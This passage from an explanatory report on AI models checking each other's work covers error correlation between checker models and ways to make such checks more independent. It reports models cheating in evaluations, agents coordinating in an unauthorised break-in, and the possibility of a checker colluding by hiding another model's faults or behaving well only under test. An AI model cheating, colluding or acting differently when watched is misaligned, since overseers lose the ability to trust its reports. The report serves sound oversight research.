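| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8% to 63%, so switching models within one company can matter more than switching companies. InternetUA also reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, which is a problem for anyone planning to keep one in reserve as a checker.

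This is good evidence that models differ meaningfully in how often they cheat, but Gray Swan measured how models do their own tasks. A model that rarely cheats might still be poor at noticing when another model does. Cheating rates also depend on the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

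### Shared mistakes and deliberate cooperation

Deliberate cooperation would mean that the checker notices a fault but doesn't report it, in order to protect the other model. The correlations above don't measure this, because they come from questions that the models had no obvious reason to get wrong on purpose. Two models can misread the same table without cooperating, and they could cooperate even if they usually made very different mistakes.

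Agents have already acted together in ways nobody authorised. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, point out that hundreds of agents coordinated during the Hugging Face break-in and that few refused. But those agents were OpenAI models working on the same test, so the case doesn't show that another company's model, assigned to check them, would have joined in.

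An organisation can reduce honest mistakes by measuring how often two AI checkers make the same errors and replacing one if the overlap is high. This protects less against AIs cooperating to hide faults, because a model might report every fault in a test and stay silent later. People who reread a random sample of the work would notice frequent failures of either kind but would probably miss a single, carefully chosen omission.

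### Making a second opinion more independent

The simplest idea is to choose a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tried this with 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's own error rate mattered about as much as the correlation.

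A weaker model can be more independent, but at a price. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Putting their averages into the formula at the start of this section gives a rough comparison. Suppose a leading model judges 1,000 pairs of answers and gets 80 wrong:

| Second checker | Mistakes caught | Verdicts disputed |
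|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with unrelated mistakes | 74 | 147 |
| Another leading model | 32 | 65 |
| Small open-weight model | 44 | 348 |

The small model catches more mistakes than the second leading model, but people have to check 348 disputes to find 44 mistakes. Curl's maintainers have had a similar problem, with many false bug reports to check for each real bug.

A different kind of tool may check an AI's work better than a similar AI would. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that pairs of chatbot-style models shared 52% of their mistakes when labelling political texts, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. RoBERTa, an older kind of language model, made different mistakes, apparently because it relied more on the researchers' own labelled examples. For some tasks, a calculation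 or a search of the original records would be an even more independent check.

Tieman and Markou suggest choosing models by how differently they write. They measure how much smaller two models' answers become when compressed together, since similar texts compress well together. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the method needs no answer key.

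Where trusted answers exist, an organisation can directly measure how much the checkers' misses overlap. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set, and used about 100 examples for some of their tests. That may be too few for good checkers. If each misses 10%, each will miss only about ten examples, which is too few to reliably tell an overlap of three from an overlap of six.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that requires no trusted answers. A user asks each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models say yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake, and the user can tell without knowing which number is larger. But if both say only that 61 is larger, the check misses the mistake because their answers are consistent.

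The value of a second opinion also depends on what the second model is given and when. If it gets only a draft about train brakes, it can check the draft's figures but may miss other options, such as lower speed limits. It is more likely to find them if it gets the original accident records and lists options before it gets the draft. A person who works through the records in the same way may add more than a third model would.
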